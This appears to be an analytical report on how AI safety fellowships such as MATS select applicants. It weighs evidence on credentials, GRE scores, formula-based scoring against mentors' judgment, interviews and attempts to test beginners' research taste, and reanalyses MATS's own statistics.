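In *A Critical Disconnect* (2020), Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues similarly found that in emergency medicine, none of grades, exam scores or the programme's own ranking of applicants predicted ratings after a year of training. Those ratings measured clinical work, which is only distantly comparable to research.

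### The GRE and published papers

Studies of the GRE, the American test for graduate applicants, are more relevant because several of them count research papers. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) analysed 495 students at Vanderbilt University. GRE scores moderately predicted their first-semester grades, but not whether they finished the PhD, won a fellowship or published more first-author papers. This pattern is plausible because the GRE is an exam and much of the first semester is also assessed by exam.

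*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) found much the same among 280 students at the University of North Carolina. Students who published three or more first-author papers had about the same GRE scores and undergraduate grades as those who published none. They also had no more months of earlier research experience, which is a concern for programmes that select on it. Only their referees' ratings differed, most clearly between the most productive students and those who had been co-authors but never first authors.

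Range restriction applies to both studies. A critic writing in Skeptic objects that research of this kind, including the Vanderbilt study, covers students who got in partly because of their high scores. In North Carolina, the students' quantitative scores varied about 60% as much as those of all test-takers. By the formula for direct range restriction, a validity of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.19 in such a group. Detecting a correlation of that size would take around 230 students, so the sample was just about large enough, although comparing four groups of students is less sensitive than calculating a correlation.

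The Vanderbilt results may also suffer from collider bias, because the committee had no minimum score but required applicants with low scores to excel in another part of the application. The paper counts came from a survey of students who had finished their PhDs, so they left out everyone who had dropped out.

Data from a separate Vanderbilt programme for underrepresented students partly address the objection. From 2007 to 2011, the programme admitted 32 people without considering their GRE scores, relying on references, personal statements and interviews. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 28 who completed a PhD, whose scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. It concludes that the data rule out even a mild relationship between scores and outcomes.

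A study of 28 people is too small to support that conclusion. A quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more papers, with a 95% interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the top of that interval, a student at the 80th percentile would publish about 2.7 times as many papers as one at the 20th. The study better supports the claim that a programme can ignore test scores and still find productive researchers if it reads the rest of the application carefully. The 28 students published a median of two first-author papers, the same as 209 students whom Vanderbilt admitted in the usual way during those years.

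The wider literature is also divided. According to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*, Kuncel and colleagues found that grades and GRE scores usefully predicted both doctoral grades and publications. But Petersen and colleagues found that GRE scores didn't predict how long 1,805 science and engineering students took to finish, or which of them left in the first year. On balance, test scores are probably a weak predictor of research performance and a better predictor of coursework performance.

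There is less evidence about elite universities. Hall and colleagues cite an earlier study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which the ranking of a student's undergraduate institution didn't predict success in graduate school. But the study covered only 52 students, and other students at the university criticised its vague definition of success.

### How MATS treats education

MATS has admitted people with a wide range of education. Its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the educational background of the 63 fellows. The MATS selection analysis, in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, gives the education of applicants to later rounds.

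| Highest level | Fellows, winter 2023–24 | Applicants, summer 2024 | Applicants, winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Bachelor's | 38% | 44% | 35% |
| Master's | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| Doctoral | 28% | 20% | 28% |

The figures for fellows include people still working towards the degree, and only 10% of fellows had completed a PhD. The doctoral share was higher among fellows than among applicants six months later, but in a group of 63 the difference could be chance. So the table shows that a doctorate isn't necessary, but it doesn't show whether having one helps.

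The selection analysis also claims that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but its table contradicts this. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree fell and the share with a doctorate rose. The doctoral share then apparently dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but the categories for that round add up to only 75%, so missing data may explain much of the drop.

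Education had no place of its own in the formula that MATS used to score Empirical applicants that summer:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how relevant the applicant's experience was to their chosen streams. Someone with a doctorate in a distant field and a research score of 9 would therefore get 5.4, less than someone without a degree who scored 6 for directly relevant work. Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical execution score, or 7% of the total, so an olympiad medal could have had only a small effect through the mathematics score.

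Credentials can still affect selection indirectly. People with doctorates have had years to build research skills, and a grader who sees a famous university on a CV may score the same project more generously. In 2023, MATS told potential applicants that its ideal candidate had technical research experience at postgraduate level, although engineering experience could replace it for some mentors. Anthropic tells applicants they don't need a PhD, and reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, which are varied but all quantitative fields.

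### When credentials should count

The case for credentials is strongest where the work needs technical depth that takes years to acquire. A mentor in a theoretical stream can't teach a fellow several years of mathematics in twelve weeks, and an IMO medal or a mathematics doctorate is good evidence that the applicant already knows enough. A fellowship with thousands of applicants also has to reject most of them after a short look, and a weak signal that takes no effort to collect may be better than none.

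A credential makes a poor cutoff. Suppose the prestige of an applicant's university has a validity of 0.15, which is a guess, and a programme uses it to reject half its applicants. The average quality of the remaining applicants rises by only 0.12 standard deviations, and the programme loses about 38% of the applicants who would have been in the top 5%. Even a mediocre short test will probably do better, if the programme has time for one.

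Credentials also reproduce the results of earlier selection. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the IMO participants in Agarwal and Gaule's study and 64% of the gold medallists. Only 10% of IMO participants in 2018 were women. *Sociodemographic factors and research experience* reports that MD-PhD programmes were less likely to accept applicants whose parents had no graduate degree, regardless of the applicants' research experience or number of publications. A fellowship that favours graduates of such programmes therefore also favours people whose parents have graduate degrees, even if it doesn't intend to.

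Every signal depends partly on opportunity, including blog posts and unpaid research, so dropping credentials could shift the advantage to applicants with more free time. But credentials are also weak evidence of research judgment, and wider access to them wouldn't fix that. Admissions committees and olympiads assess people on questions that someone else has set. A medallist may never have had to decide whether a problem was worth solving, or when to give up on it.

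A reasonable compromise is to let an exceptional credential help an applicant reach the next stage, but never to reject anyone for lacking one. For example, a theoretical stream could give its mathematical test to every olympiad medallist who applies, along with everyone whose application earned them a place. Graders could then mark the answers without knowing who has a medal.

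## Mentors' judgment compared with structured scoring

A programme has to combine each applicant's CV, test scores and essays into one decision. Mentors often do this in their heads. In structured scoring, graders instead rate every applicant on the same criteria, and a fixed rule combines the ratings. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, and the rule usually predicts at least as well as the expert. Mentors still have some good reasons for wanting to choose applicants themselves.

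### How mentors choose

A mentor typically reads applicants' CVs and answers, then invites those who seem most promising to a short interview. The mentor might ask about a past project, or describe a problem from their own research and see what the applicant suggests. Afterwards, the mentor weighs everything together. Slow coding may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another who had an interesting idea, and the mentor doesn't have to explain the difference.

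An interviewer for MATS asked seven mentors which fellows from its 2022 cohorts had impressed them and what the others lacked. The mentors valued people who kept going when a research direction failed, and who looked for help instead of struggling alone. They also mentioned concrete ideas about how AI could become dangerous, experience with machine learning, and the ability to explain progress quickly in a meeting.

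The answers concerned motivation and social skills more often than the interviewer had expected. One reader suggested that mentors may find it awkward to say that the better fellows were simply smarter. The interviewer had listened for politer ways of saying this, such as praise for someone's judgment, but rarely heard them. Another reader, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, would nearly always prefer someone in the top tenth on two or three of these motivational and social qualities to an olympiad star who was only somewhat above average on them.

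Half an hour of conversation shows very little about whether someone will persist through a month of failed experiments. In the MATS selection analysis, references from people at AI safety organisations predicted who was selected better than other references did, but adding them to the rest of the application did little to improve predictions of mentors' later ratings.

### Formulas against experts

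In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied psychology doctoral students at the University of Oregon. Professors rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, using a scale from "outstanding" down to dropping out in academic difficulty. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula using only GRE scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.38 with them, as Dawes reported in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). The committee had all three and more, and Dawes concluded that its attempts to assess other qualities had made its predictions worse.

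The comparison was somewhat unfair to the committee. It had chosen the students using its own ratings, so range restriction shrank its correlation more than the formula's. Suppose the committee's rating and the formula each have a validity of 0.4 among all applicants, and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the committee admits the top 10% on its own rating, the rating's validity among the admitted students falls to about 0.18, while the formula's falls only to about 0.28. So roughly half the gap that Dawes found could appear even if the committee were as good as the formula. Any programme will have the same problem if it compares its mentors' ratings with a formula using only the fellows those mentors chose.

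Larger reviews also favour formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6–16%.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared how well experts and formulas combined information about candidates in hiring and university admissions, which are closer to choosing fellows. For job performance, formulas had an average validity of 0.44 and experts 0.28. Experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well. For a programme that accepts 5% of applicants, a validity of 0.44 would raise average performance by about 0.9 standard deviations,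 compared with 0.6 for a validity of 0.28.

Inconsistency could explain the whole gap. Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (2014) point out in *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* that people making hiring decisions use information inconsistently and get distracted by irrelevant details. Suppose a mentor gives each piece of evidence the right weight on average but makes random errors, so that two independent ratings of the same files would correlate at only 0.4. The validity of the mentor's ratings is then the formula's validity multiplied by √0.4, or 0.44 × 0.63 = 0.28. Errors of this size are realistic, since one review put the reliability of traditional medical school interviews at about 0.42.

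Averaging several people's ratings removes some of the error in individual ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three mentors' independent ratings would have a reliability of about 0.67 and a validity of about 0.36.

The exact weights in a formula matter little. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes found that formulas with random weights could beat human judges, as long as each variable counted in the right direction. The main advantage of a formula is that it scores every candidate by the same rule.

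### Unstructured interviews

An unstructured interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting, can make a prediction worse. In an experiment by Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), students predicted two fellow students' grades for a semester. They knew both students' past grades but interviewed only one of them. Their predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.31 for the students they interviewed and 0.61 for those they didn't. Predicting from past grades alone would have given a correlation of 0.65.

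Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule. The interviewers were about as confident in their impressions of these people as in their impressions of those who answered honestly. Evidently people can build a coherent picture of a candidate from answers that mean nothing, and give it too much weight.

The experiment used students, not experienced supervisors, and past grades predict future grades unusually well. A mentor choosing among people without research records has no equally good information for an interview to dilute. But without such information, a pleasant half-hour interview can more easily determine the mentor's choice.

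Interviewers predict job performance better if they ask every candidate the same questions and score each answer. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates of the correlation between interview ratings and job performance are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter had estimated 0.51 and 0.38.

Other researchers dispute the revision. Many validity studies test people who already have the job, and Sackett and colleagues argued that range restriction in these studies is usually too small to justify the large corrections in earlier reviews. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that employers had selected these people somehow, so omitting the correction understates the tests' validity. Sackett and colleagues answered that the restriction is large only if employers selected on something closely related to the test. The outcome strongly affects how useful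 ability tests appear, but structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones on both sets of figures.

### The MATS composite

For summer 2026, MATS used a formula to decide which Empirical applicants the streams would review. The formula combined grades from language models into a score from 0 to 4, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills.

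Technical execution was itself a weighted sum of three grades:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Take an invented physics graduate who is excellent at mathematics, has done good research in an adjacent area (a relevance multiplier of 0.85), and has little experience of machine learning:

| Criterion | Grade | Contribution to the score |
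|---|---|---|
| Research skills (adjacent) | 3 | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275 |
| Machine learning engineering | 2 | 0.35 × 0.50 × 2 = 0.350 |
| Software engineering | 3 | 0.35 × 0.30 × 3 = 0.315 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 0.35 × 0.20 × 4 = 0.280 |
| Soft skills | 2 | 0.15 × 2 = 0.300 |
| Total | | 2.52 |

The physicist's score is probably borderline. Applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46, but the 14 who missed the cutoff and got through on their coding test averaged 2.55. The physicist's total would have been 2.75 if the grader had called the research "direct" and 2.15 if the grader had called it "distant". A single decision about relevance can therefore change an applicant's score by 0.60, nearly as much as the 0.68 gap between the average finalist and the average applicant MATS rejected at this stage.

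MATS chose the weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?*, one of the studies in the MATS selection analysis, reports that these weights predicted the streams' choices no better than equal weights on all five criteria, with AUCs of 0.674 and 0.675. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.71, but this was measured on the same applicants used to fit them. Dawes's work would lead one to expect equal weights to do as well, and the result suggests that MATS should focus more on the grades than on the weights.

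The grades are still judgments, even though a formula combines them. RAND, a research organisation, notes that language models used as graders can be biased and can give results that are unstable or differ from experts' judgments, especially in specialised fields. If a model grades people too highly when they describe their projects in fashionable terms, the formula will pass that error on to every applicant.

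Nobody knows yet whether the composite predicts research performance. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* acknowledges that the skill counts that predicted mentors' ratings poorly in older cohorts are not a fair test of the full rubric. MATS could run the full rubric on those old applications and compare the results with the ratings it already has.

A language model also advised each stream on its applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended 98% of the applicants whom streams later ranked, but it recommended applicants in 91% of all cases, so random choice at the same rate would have caught 91%. The strength of the recommendation was more useful. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants whom the model strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended, and 0.7% of those it advised against.

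### Whether mentors agreed with the composite

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 Empirical applicants, of whom at least one stream ranked 147. This high AUC partly reflects MATS's use of the composite to decide which applicants the streams saw. The 892 applicants who didn't reach the streams could not be ranked, and most of them didn't reach the streams because their composites were low.

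Even a random number could have looked impressive under these conditions. Suppose MATS had given each applicant a random score, sent the top 791 to the streams, and let the streams choose without regard to the score. Everyone ranked would have outscored all 892 people below the cutoff, who made up 58% of the unranked applicants. They would have outscored the other 42% half the time. The AUC would have been

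0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79

Among the 791 applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.72). This is the better figure, although range restriction probably makes it somewhat too low. If mentors saw the composite before choosing, some of the agreement may come from mentors following it.

Once streams had picked their favourites, the composite only weakly predicted how they ranked them. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between composite and ranking from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams that ranked at least five people, and concludes that some streams follow the composite closely while others rank on something else. But most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, and chance can easily produce extreme correlations in groups that small. The spread is almost exactly what chance would produce if the underlying correlation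 were about 0.15 in every stream.

### The composite and an independent test

Mentors' choices are a poor check on the composite, because mentors may like the same things on a CV as the graders do. The five-hour engineering task set by Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream is a more independent check, because MATS did not help design it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 (interval −0.17 to +0.26) between composite and task scores among the 87 applicants who completed the task.

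Range restriction makes this weak evidence against the composite. If these applicants' composites varied half as much as those of the whole pool, the top of the interval would correspond to a validity of nearly 0.5 among all applicants. The task also tested engineering, whereas half the composite measures research skills. The software engineering grade did slightly better than the composite, with a correlation of 0.15, and the mathematics grade did worse, at −0.17, but both correlations could easily be due to chance.

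The result suggests that the composite can't replace a work test for this stream. The six people who received offers averaged 31.8 on the test, compared with 22.2 for the 80 who were rejected after their results were reviewed. The two groups' average composites were much closer, at 2.87 and 2.72.

### Two student groups that checked their scores

Two student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have tested how well they chose people for their introductory discussion programmes. At Yale, interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and added up the scores. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside later ranked the participants in each cohort by how involved they became with the group, from dropping out to becoming its president.

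| Cohort | People interviewed | Correlation between score and involvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

McCurdy and Woodside concluded that their scores had failed to predict involvement, and the group decided to accept everyone above a basic standard.

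Commenters objected that the study covered only people who had scored high enough to get in. One compared this with professional basketball, where height has little to do with players' pay, although teams are right to prefer tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts. That is a good answer for those cohorts, because admitting 15 of 22 people would reduce a validity of 0.3 only to about 0.21.

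The small sample is a bigger problem. Each cohort had only about 15 fellows, so the average correlation of −0.05 has a wide interval, from roughly −0.3 to +0.2. The scores may have been somewhat useful or quite useless. The decision still made sense for Yale, because the interviews took a lot of time and the group had enough volunteers to run more discussions. But a research fellowship with 20 applicants per place can't admit everyone.

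The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) found that its total scores moderately predicted fellows' overall performance, which combined involvement with the quality of their contributions to discussions. The total scores explained about 35% of the variation in performance. When the group entered the interview score and five written criteria as separate variables, these explained 69%. As at Yale, the total scores didn't predict involvement alone.

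The LSE group didn't report its sample size, but a result that explains 35% of the variation and is significant only at the 10% level implies about ten fellows, if the group used the standard test. With ten people, six sets of random numbers would explain about 67% of the variation, so the 69% explained by the separate criteria is no evidence that they worked. A commenter also suspected that some of the criteria measured the wrong thing. For instance, fellows who scored higher on open-mindedness tended to be less involved.

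In the LSE interview, groups of four to six applicants discussed an article, estimated a quantity such as the number of piano tuners in London, and debated a difficult trade-off while a facilitator took notes and scored them. This was effectively a work test, because the programme consisted of discussions, and the scores predicted how well people later contributed to them. However, facilitators also rated those later contributions. If the same person rated a fellow both times, a good first impression could have raised both scores.

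### The mentors' case for discretion

Mentors often argue that they need someone who suits a particular project, and that a general score can't measure this. According to *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a former MATS fellow, some mentors want engineers to implement their experiments, while others want something more like research assistants to help develop their ideas. One mentor told applicants that anyone planning to work very independently should probably choose another mentor.

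*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, another part of the MATS selection analysis, supports this argument. It groups the streams by research area and estimates how much each criterion raised an applicant's chance of being ranked. Mathematics mattered a lot to interpretability streams, with a coefficient of 1.16, but not to streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, where it was −0.11. Streams working on AI control gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The samples are fairly small, but the difference in mathematics is probably too large to be due to chance.

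Streams with different needs can still use structured scoring. An interpretability stream, for example, could use its own formula that gives more weight to mathematics. A mentor's discretion is more valuable when fit depends on something hard to write down in advance, such as whether an applicant's half-finished idea would solve a problem the mentor has been stuck on.

A formula can also miss a rare strength. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. The formula may be very accurate, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. In alignment, a mentor might discover that an applicant with an ordinary score has independently built the tool the project needs. But almost every applicant is unusual in some way, and a mentor who makes exceptions for a third of them is again choosing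 by impression.

Some evidence from MATS suggests that the composite missed promising people. Fourteen trainees from a stream with its own training phase scored too low to pass the central review for summer 2026, but *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that at least one stream ranked eight of them (57%), compared with 19% of all Empirical finalists. The rankings may have come from the stream that had trained them, though, in which case the rankings show only that its mentor disagreed with the composite, not that the mentor was right.

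Mentors work with the fellows they choose for months, which is a good reason to give them the final say. It isn't evidence that they predict fellows' performance well, since a mentor sees only a few fellows a year and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A mentor may also work harder with someone they chose personally, which would make the choice look better than it was.

### Scoring first and choosing afterwards

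Kuncel, Klieger and Ones recommend using a formula to narrow the field before people make the final decision. At Oregon, Dawes found that a cutoff on a formula could have saved the committee reading time by removing 55% of the applicants it rejected, without removing anyone it accepted.

The right cutoff for MATS is much less clear. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a minimum score at around the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reached the streams, and claims that this would exclude nobody with a serious chance. Its own table contradicts this:

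| Position among finalists by composite | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 58 | 19% |
| Second | 59 | 7% |
| Third | 56 | 30% |
| Fourth | 62 | 2% |
| Fifth | 53 | 28% |
| Highest tenth | 58 | 38% |

A minimum at the 30th percentile would have excluded about a quarter (32 of 130) of the people in this sample whom streams ranked. Some low scorers had reached the streams by other routes, which may explain why the rates are so erratic. MATS should find out what happened before imposing a strict minimum.

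MATS let 118 applicants past the cutoff because the language model had recommended them to particular streams, and streams ranked 11% of them. Applicants who bypassed the cutoff through the coding test did better, but the comparison between them and the 14 weakest normal entrants is misleading. Those 14 had an average composite of 0.06 out of 4, which looks more like missing data than very weak applications.

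Programmes can also include the mentor's rating in the formula. Suppose the formula has a validity of 0.44 and the mentor's rating 0.28. If the two correlate at 0.64, the rating is only a noisier measure of what the formula already contains, and the best combination still has a validity of 0.44. If they correlate at 0.3, because the mentor has noticed something new, the combination reaches 0.47. The gain is small, but it takes no extra work if the mentor is interviewing people anyway.

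A mentor's overall impression seems to be more useful when it comes after scoring specific traits. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes redesigning interviews for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits, scoring each trait before going on to the next. After scoring all six, they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum. Mentors could similarly score an applicant's technical skill, response to criticism and fit with the project separately before deciding how much they want to work with the applicant.

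A programme that adopts a cutoff could let each stream admit one person from below it, provided the mentor writes down the reason beforehand. If 40 streams each admitted one person this way and the programme admitted 80 other fellows normally, an independent assessment of everyone's work after one round could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups.

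## Whether research taste can be detected in beginners or only taught

Research taste is good judgment about which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. It is hard to write into a scoring formula, and beginners have had few chances to exercise it. Some programmes test applicants for it anyway, while many mentors think fellows can pick it up during a project. If taste comes only from years of research, testing beginners for it wastes their time. But if some beginners already have it, a programme that ignores it may be rejecting its best applicants.

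### The parts of taste

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, defines taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In *My research process* (2025), Nanda applies the word to any open-ended decision during a project, including which anomalies to follow up and which experiment would give a conclusive result. The broader definition is more useful to selectors because a beginner may be bad at one kind of decision and good at another.

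| Part of taste | What an applicant could do to show it | Field knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Say which of several projects matters most, and why | A lot |
| Designing experiments | Propose a comparison that separates two explanations | Some |
| Doubting one's own results | Find another explanation for a result and a way to check it | Little, for simple cases |
| Knowing when to stop | Drop or change a project as the evidence comes in | Some, plus several weeks |

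Choosing problems depends most on knowing the field, since a newcomer can't tell whether other groups have already tried an idea. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. Nanda says that taste often transfers badly from other fields. In summer 2023, MATS fellows, who had passed a demanding selection process, submitted research plans halfway through the main part of the programme. They tended to lose the most marks on justifying their choice of problem, which meant describing the threat from AI and how their work would reduce it, and did better on the plan for the research itself.

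Skepticism about results can show much earlier. Suppose an applicant sees a chart in which a new training method beats an old one, and the accompanying description mentions that the new method used twice as much data. Noticing the problem requires careful reading but almost no knowledge of alignment. However, people doubt a stranger's results more easily than their own. Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and he thinks researchers generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are accurate. An applicant's confidence in an interview is therefore poor evidence of taste.

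Knowing when to abandon a project is the hardest part of research taste to observe, because the decision comes weeks into the work. A programme could partly simulate this decision by showing applicants the log of a finished project one week at a time and asking after each week whether they would continue. If it used several projects, half of which had failed, applicants couldn't do well by always choosing to continue.

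### Lending taste, teaching it and selecting for it

Nanda considers talent important but thinks taste is "largely learned". He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples to improve. Researchers get few examples, because they may wait months or years to find out whether a problem was a good choice. In the meantime, he thinks his main role as a supervisor is to lend fellows his own taste, for instance by helping them choose a problem or abandon a dead end. Yet he also calls taste "a key differentiator I look for", and it is one of the qualities he grades in his application task.

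These positions are compatible. If taste grows slowly, a twelve-week fellowship won't produce much of it, so an applicant who arrives with some will probably keep that advantage throughout.

MATS's leadership says many of its technical mentors think fellows can learn taste on the job. The critic who had complained about recent fellows agreed that this is often possible, but worried about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), by Ethan Perez, who has mentored at MATS, gives some idea of how much one researcher values taste. When judging a collaborator, he gives 20% of the weight to driving the project's direction, and half of that is for day-to-day decisions such as which experiments to prioritise.

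Other mentors look for taste from the start. A successful applicant to OpenAI's MATS stream in 2026 described the interview as "mainly aimed at assessing research taste". Another MATS mentor selected people who seemed "happy to just sit around and think" without feeling pressure to produce visible results. This is more a temperament than a skill, but it may help people develop deeper ideas.

When mentors supply the research taste, it is harder to check whether selecting fellows for it works. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows had complete control over their research direction, while another quarter worked on a project that their mentor had assigned or listed. If the mentor chose the problem and designed the main experiment, the resulting paper reveals little about the fellow's taste. A test of research taste could therefore fail to predict publications from the fellowship but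 still predict who does well afterwards, without a mentor's judgment to rely on.

### Whether research gives enough feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent.

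Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition is reliable only when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Experts making long-term political forecasts do not meet both, and their forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

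Designing and debugging experiments seems to meet both conditions, since a researcher can run many small experiments in a month and see the results. Choosing problems gives far less practice. Suppose a researcher tests four ideas a year, and 60% of them succeed when half would have succeeded by chance. The researcher would need to test about 190 ideas, which would take nearly 50 years, to have an 80% chance of showing statistically that this was more than luck. People can learn without statistical proof, and a failed project usually teaches them more than the fact that it failed. Still, the slow feedback suggests that even senior researchers may not know how good their own taste is.

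Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them. A senior researcher who likes an idea may similarly give it the best student and the most computing time, which makes it more likely to succeed. Ideas the researcher dismisses may never be tested.

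A mentor with excellent research taste may still be bad at recognising it in an applicant, because expertise in one task usually doesn't extend to every related task. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers, who do the same kind of work as a mentor reading applications.

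### How well people forecast results

If experienced researchers have good taste, they should be able to predict which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, most of whom had published on their assigned topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, predicting which method did better on most of a set of benchmarks.

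A majority vote of the five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best expert on each topic had a combined score of 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts using the same answers that were scored. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently would average about 69%. The experts didn't agree much with each other either. They sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people guessing at random, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

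With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%, so they may have had some skill. They also had much less time than someone choosing a real project. But they often favoured the more mathematically complicated idea when it was the worse one, and mentors could easily make the same mistake.

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs before training, and 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. On the experts' 45 pairs, the trained system scored 64.4%. This suggests that valid cues exist and that the experts had not learned them, perhaps because nobody sees the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons in ordinary research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, using 11,488 pairs.

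Wen and colleagues had no group of novices, so their results don't show whether experience helps. The best comparison comes from economics, where DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task. They compared these forecasts with those of PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. The experts forecast the size of the effects better than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the incentives. Neither academic rank nor citations predicted accuracy among the experts.

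This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to find taste in beginners, because choosing between projects is more like ranking incentives than estimating the size of their effects. But everyone has some experience of what motivates people, while few people have any intuition about what happens inside a language model. Experts have also predicted more accurately than non-experts how information changes support for education spending.

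Experts can also agree and all be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of 50 tests in which companies had shown each website visitor one of two versions of a page. The experts agreed strongly but were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were most confident. Their opinions overlapped so much that the panel provided less information than two independent judges would have. Agreement among a programme's graders therefore doesn't show that the programme is detecting taste.

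Alignment researchers don't reliably agree on which research proposals are better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher shared the preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the first researcher felt strongly confident. It was 77% for a set of 92 pairs of proposals chosen partly because one had scored much higher than the other.

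Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from valuing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The same model wrote all the proposals, so real applicants' ideas probably vary more and may be easier to tell apart. Still, if a single mentor grades proposals for taste, the grades may mostly reflect that mentor's preferences. Having two graders discuss their scores should help.

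### The MATS taste test

MATS tried to measure taste directly with its summer 2026 test, in which applicants reasoned about a fictional research situation. The MATS selection analysis compares 393 applicants' scores with whether any stream ranked them and reports an AUC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.69).

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
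| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

The table leaves out the 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI. The AUC includes them, which probably makes it slightly too low.

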